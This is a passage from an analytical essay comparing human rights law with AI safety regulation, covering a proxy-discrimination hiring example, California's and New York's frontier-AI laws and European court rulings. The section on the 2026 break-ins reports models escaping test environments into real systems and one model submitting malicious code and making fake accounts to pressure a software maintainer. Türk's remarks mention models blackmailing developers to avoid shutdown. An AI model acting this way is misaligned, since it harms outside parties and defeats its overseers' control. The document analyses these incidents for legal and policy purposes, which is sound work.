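O'Flaherty's argument also faces a philosophical difficulty. Sartor adopts the view of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen that human rights are ethical demands first and may go beyond anything in a treaty. If that is right, anyone who dismisses ethics as subjective also casts doubt on the moral basis of human rights. O'Flaherty's best answer is that countries with different outlooks negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's 1948 statement of basic rights, and have reaffirmed it since. Lawyers can work from that agreement without first settling why people have rights. This is a practical answer, though, and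 the drafters of UNESCO's recommendation could defend their own text in a similar way.

### A hiring tool that uses a proxy for sex

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and trains it on the company's past hiring decisions. The software has no data on sex, but it rejects people with gaps in their employment. If 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have such a gap, 90 men and 60 women get through. The gap serves as a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for a characteristic missing from the software's data. Saslow and Lorenz explain that something similar can happen in lending, where an applicant's old school may reveal their neighbourhood and, indirectly, their race. They also mention an Amazon recruiting algorithm that was biased against women.

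| | EU ethics guidelines | Equality law and the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must do | Avoid unfair bias, involve the people affected and work through the checklist, all voluntarily | Avoid criteria that put women at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify them; respect the limits on fully automated decisions |
| Who can complain | Anyone, but only to the employer or the software company | A rejected applicant, to a court or a data protection authority, often with help from an equality body |
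| What follows | Whatever the employer decides | Possible compensation, fines or an order to change the process |

The guidelines could prevent the harm. An employer that compared the results for men and women before using the software would notice the difference and could drop the criterion before rejecting anyone. It might do so even if the criterion were lawful.

Equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended to exclude women. A neutral rule that disadvantages one sex is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If the employer argued that the job requires recent experience, a court would consider whether a skills test could serve the same purpose with less harm to women, which is again a question of proportionality. If recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, an applicant could also rely on the SCHUFA ruling under the GDPR,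 though a court might not extend it from credit scores to hiring.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, not those of the other 199 people. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a program from the 1970s screened applicants by imitating the school's selection panel, and its gradings correlated 90–95% with the panel's. It also marked down women and people with non-European-sounding names, as the Society for Computers and Law recounts. Britain had outlawed sex and race discrimination in employment and education in the mid-1970s, but the case reached the Commission for Racial Equality only in 1986, when two of the school's senior lecturers reported it.

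## Human rights law compared with AI safety regulation

Supporters of the safety-led approach worry about harm that nobody can put right afterwards, unlike a wrongful rejection by a medical school, which can still offer the applicant a place years later. They want rules for the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, to guard against dangers such as help with building a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a system. O'Flaherty shares some of this worry, but has said far less about it than about discrimination.

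### O'Flaherty on general intelligence, human control and weapons

O'Flaherty listed five concerns about AI in his Dublin speech of 2023 and again in Paris in January 2025. One of them, which he called "somewhat more apocalyptic", was that people would hand decisions over to machines. In Dublin he gave autonomous weapons as his example. In Paris he also cited artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. He hoped that machines enslaving humans would remain science fiction, but said progress towards AGI should "strike fear into the heart" of anyone who cares about humanity.

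Some scientists want an absolute ban on AGI. O'Flaherty thought it "premature to form a view" on such a ban. He added that countries with stronger democracies and a stronger rule of law will have less need to consider bans, and deferred further discussion of the subject.

That last remark needs more argument than he gave it. Independent courts and free elections make it less likely that a government will abuse AI, but they do not help an engineer keep control of a model. Democracies also ban technologies, sometimes through human rights law. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a ban on human cloning, as a protocol to its treaty on human rights and biomedicine. O'Flaherty could therefore support a ban on AGI without abandoning his legal approach.

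In *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to parliamentarians in London, O'Flaherty (2025) thanked the United Kingdom for the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but O'Flaherty praised the declaration for its attention to the state's duty to protect people. The risks he listed ranged from privacy to data centres' use of electricity and water, and did not include AGI or catastrophe.

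O'Flaherty was much firmer about human control, saying there is "no circumstance" in which people may let a machine do its own work without oversight. Read strictly, this would rule out AI agents that work for hours with nobody checking each step. He probably meant that somebody must be able to step in, but he did not explain how closely that person must watch.

On 13 November 2026, O'Flaherty applied the same principle to war. In the Council of Europe statement *AI in conflict* (2026), he pictured an automated "factory of targets" and called on states to disarm AI, though he stopped short of demanding a total ban. Ancsy (2026), in *Európa Tanács*, reports that he accepted that AI, used responsibly, could help protect civilians or reduce military casualties. Governments were due to meet in Geneva three days later to discuss opening talks on a treaty, and he wanted them to write into law that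 people must keep meaningful control over the use of force and answer for it. He also warned that technology developed for war could end up disrupting civilian infrastructure.

O'Flaherty comes close to the safety-led approach on weapons, because he wants binding limits before the worst harms occur. Such limits would fill a gap, since, as he complained in Paris, the AI Act and the Framework Convention largely leave out security and defence.

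### The case for acting before release

Courts mostly act after harm has happened. That can work when the damage is limited and the defendant can pay. But no judgment could reverse an engineered pandemic, and the company responsible might go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. If the harm were severe enough, there might be no functioning court and nobody left to sue.

The danger may also arise before a model is put to ordinary use. A model that can break into computers has that ability while its developers are still testing it, before a bank, employer or police force has bought it, so a law that covers only customers' use of the model would apply too late.

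California and New York have both passed laws aimed at such harm (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

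| Measure | What frontier developers must do | Can officials stop a model beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No approval needed before release |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | No approval needed before release |
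| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Assess risks, accept outside testing and evaluators inside the company, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Yes, the government could block risky training |

The two state laws are milder than the arguments for them suggest. Developers write their own safety frameworks, as they wrote their own ethics codes, although a company in California can now be penalized for breaking the framework it published. Only Amodei's plan would give a government the power to stop development.

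Amodei opposes a general pause. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. But it does not rebut the argument about irreversible harm, whose merit does not depend on whether the person making it runs a company.

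### Testing a use or testing a model

In Dublin, O'Flaherty said it was "not good enough" to test an application on the day it leaves the factory without considering its later use. The risk to people becomes clear only in context. He also wanted repeated tests, because feedback loops can make errors grow.

The risk of discrimination depends on how a model is used. The same language model might do no harm when summarising meeting minutes but a great deal when sorting asylum claims. The result depends on the applicants, the records and the officials who read the output, and the developer cannot fully reproduce these before release.

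Other dangers depend much less on the customer. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software has that ability whether a school or a bank uses it. Testing by use also relies on the user's cooperation, and a criminal planning an attack will not carry out a human rights impact assessment. Only the developer, or somebody else with access to the model, can therefore look for the dangerous ability in advance.

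O'Flaherty and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, have drawn analogies to different kinds of regulation. O'Flaherty's analogy was to the rules of the road, which govern how cars are used. He asked his London audience to imagine Henry Ford telling Parliament in 1900 that cars needed no such rules because each would regulate itself. Türk's was to the rules for milk, most of which apply before anyone drinks it. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he pointed out in November 2026 that a bottle of milk cannot reach a shop without layers of testing and regulation.

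Cars need both kinds of rule, and the AI Act applies both to AI. It sets rules for high-risk uses and also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, look for ways to make them misbehave and reduce any systemic risk. O'Flaherty defends the Act, so his point about the factory is best read as a demand for further tests after release, not an objection to testing the model itself.

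### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and others reported similar incidents, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). In Anthropic's cases, staff had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

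Much existing law was relevant. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computers. However, prosecutors cannot put a model on trial, and they would struggle to prove intent if the staff believed the test was sealed. A company whose systems a model had entered could sue the developer for negligence if it could prove carelessness and loss. Where the GDPR applied, a leak of personal data could also bring fines and claims for compensation. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 15 US state attorneys general demanded the preservation of evidence in the OpenAI case.

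The newer AI laws fitted this kind of incident surprisingly badly. SB 53 was already in force, but its duty to report a loss of control applies only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A break-in that caused a company only some data loss and brief disruption would probably not qualify on that ground. The AI Act exempts most testing of a model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether a test that reached the real world by accident counts as one.

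None of these laws would reliably have prevented the break-ins. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but the most useful safeguard would have been an independent check of the test environment before the test began. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies might have done that. Government testers also make mistakes. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

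Human rights law applied more directly to that British test than to the companies' tests. The Convention makes the United Kingdom responsible for what its own agencies do, so the maintainer would not need to rely on the state's positive obligation to control a private firm. They would still have to show that the pressure was serious enough to interfere with a right.

The incidents also complicate the choice between the two kinds of test. Testers were measuring what the models could do, as the safety-led approach recommends, and this testing created the opportunity for the incidents. A test's safety depended on its context, especially on whether the network connection was live. O'Flaherty's advice to look at actual conditions would have been useful if someone had counted the test as a use of AI.

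Remedies after the event were adequate because the victims were identifiable and the damage was small. They would be much less useful if a more capable model disabled a hospital network or copied itself to machines its developers could not find.

### The right to life and dangerous activities

In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The refuse slid onto the slum houses below and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

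Besides condemning the failure to act on one warning, the judges held that states must regulate dangerous activities in advance, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The rules must cover the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity, require operators to take practical precautions and ensure that the public is informed. These requirements would go well beyond SB 53 if applied to a frontier laboratory. O'Flaherty could cite the judgment against anyone who thinks human rights law offers only compensation to survivors.

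UN human rights bodies have taken steps towards applying the right to life, or human rights duties more broadly, to AI. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee concluded that states should not develop autonomous weapons lacking human judgement unless they have established that using them would respect the right to life. The committee also held that a state can violate this right by neglecting a foreseeable threat even if nobody dies. In June 2026 Türk's office published a report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes human rights due diligence, the practice of looking for and dealing with possible harm, as the report's foundational concept. None of this binds a court, and no court appears to have applied *Öneryıldız* to an AI developer.

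A claimant who asked the European Court of Human Rights to apply the duty to protect life to catastrophic AI risk would first have to establish that risk. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the authorities had an expert report about a particular rubbish tip, whereas experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The court has become more flexible about uncertainty. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about illegal waste dumping, it held that Italy had to protect residents even without scientific certainty about the effect on each of them. But Italy had known about the general danger for years. The 2026 break-ins make it harder for governments to claim they were unaware that people could lose control of AI, though they are not evidence that mass deaths are likely.

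Low-probability risks are also hard to challenge through individual human rights complaints. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 deaths on average, which would justify considerable expense to prevent, but spread evenly over eight billion people it gives each person a one-in-80-million risk. Nobody could easily show that the danger affected them more than anyone else, which is roughly what an individual complaint to the European Court of Human Rights requires.

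In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Smuha argued that AI can harm society without a clearly identifiable victim and that legislators should borrow from environmental law. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four individual women but allowed an association of older women to sue over climate change, and found Switzerland's climate rules inadequate under Article 8. An association might try the same with AI, but the judges stressed the special features of climate change and had decades of agreed science to rely on. A UN scientific panel on AI, which Türk has welcomed, might eventually provide similar agreed science.

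Even a successful claimant might get a late or inadequate remedy. The court ruled in *Öneryıldız* eleven years after the explosion. It can order urgent interim measures, but it mostly uses them to halt deportations and similar acts against particular people. It also lets governments largely choose how to protect rights, so it would be unlikely to require licences or a pause in development. On the day of the Swiss ruling, it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions. Someone in Lisbon would probably face the same obstacle in suing the United Kingdom over a laboratory in London, and the Convention does not bind the United States or China.

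Human rights law can therefore justify safety legislation, and perhaps require a European state to pass some, but it cannot replace it. Judges are poorly placed to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to train. Legislators and technical regulators have to set that limit, and they need the power to enforce it before anyone is harmed.

### Türk's warnings of existential risk

Türk has emphasized this concern more than O'Flaherty has. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, he warned that AI could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). In September, he told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, with independent verification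 and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains.

He considers an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This standard applies to the model itself, regardless of its intended use. Taken literally, the escape criterion would already make some of the models in that summer's incidents too powerful.

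Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* that Türk's office explained the danger in more modest terms, as disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. Those harms are grave, but most fall well short of human extinction. Türk called human rights "a way to navigate" the problem, but he did not build a legal case by explaining which treaty duty would require a red line. *Öneryıldız* could have helped him do so.

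At a summit in Geneva on 19 November, he said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and complained that there were still no common rules to pace AI development. He also said that people discussing the chances of civilisational collapse should ask "who decides what chances we take?" Safety proposals can easily miss this question. A company might estimate the risk correctly and still have no right to impose it on everyone else. The duty to inform the public, set out in *Öneryıldız*, supports the same point, and the published frameworks in California and New York meet a small part of that duty.

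### Catastrophe and present harm

Critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, a reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They wanted regulators to focus on the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, companies also benefit when the public worries about future machines and forgets who is responsible for present ones.

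Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The public can evidently worry about both at once, but parliaments and regulators have limited time and staff, and the experiments did not measure how they divide them.

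Protecting whistleblowers and giving outside researchers access can serve both human rights and AI safety, since either group can expose a biased hiring tool or a reckless test. Türk followed his September warning with a reminder about AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. But the overlap is partial. Licensing frontier laboratories would not have helped the people SyRI scored, since SyRI was, by the Dutch State's account, a simple decision tree.
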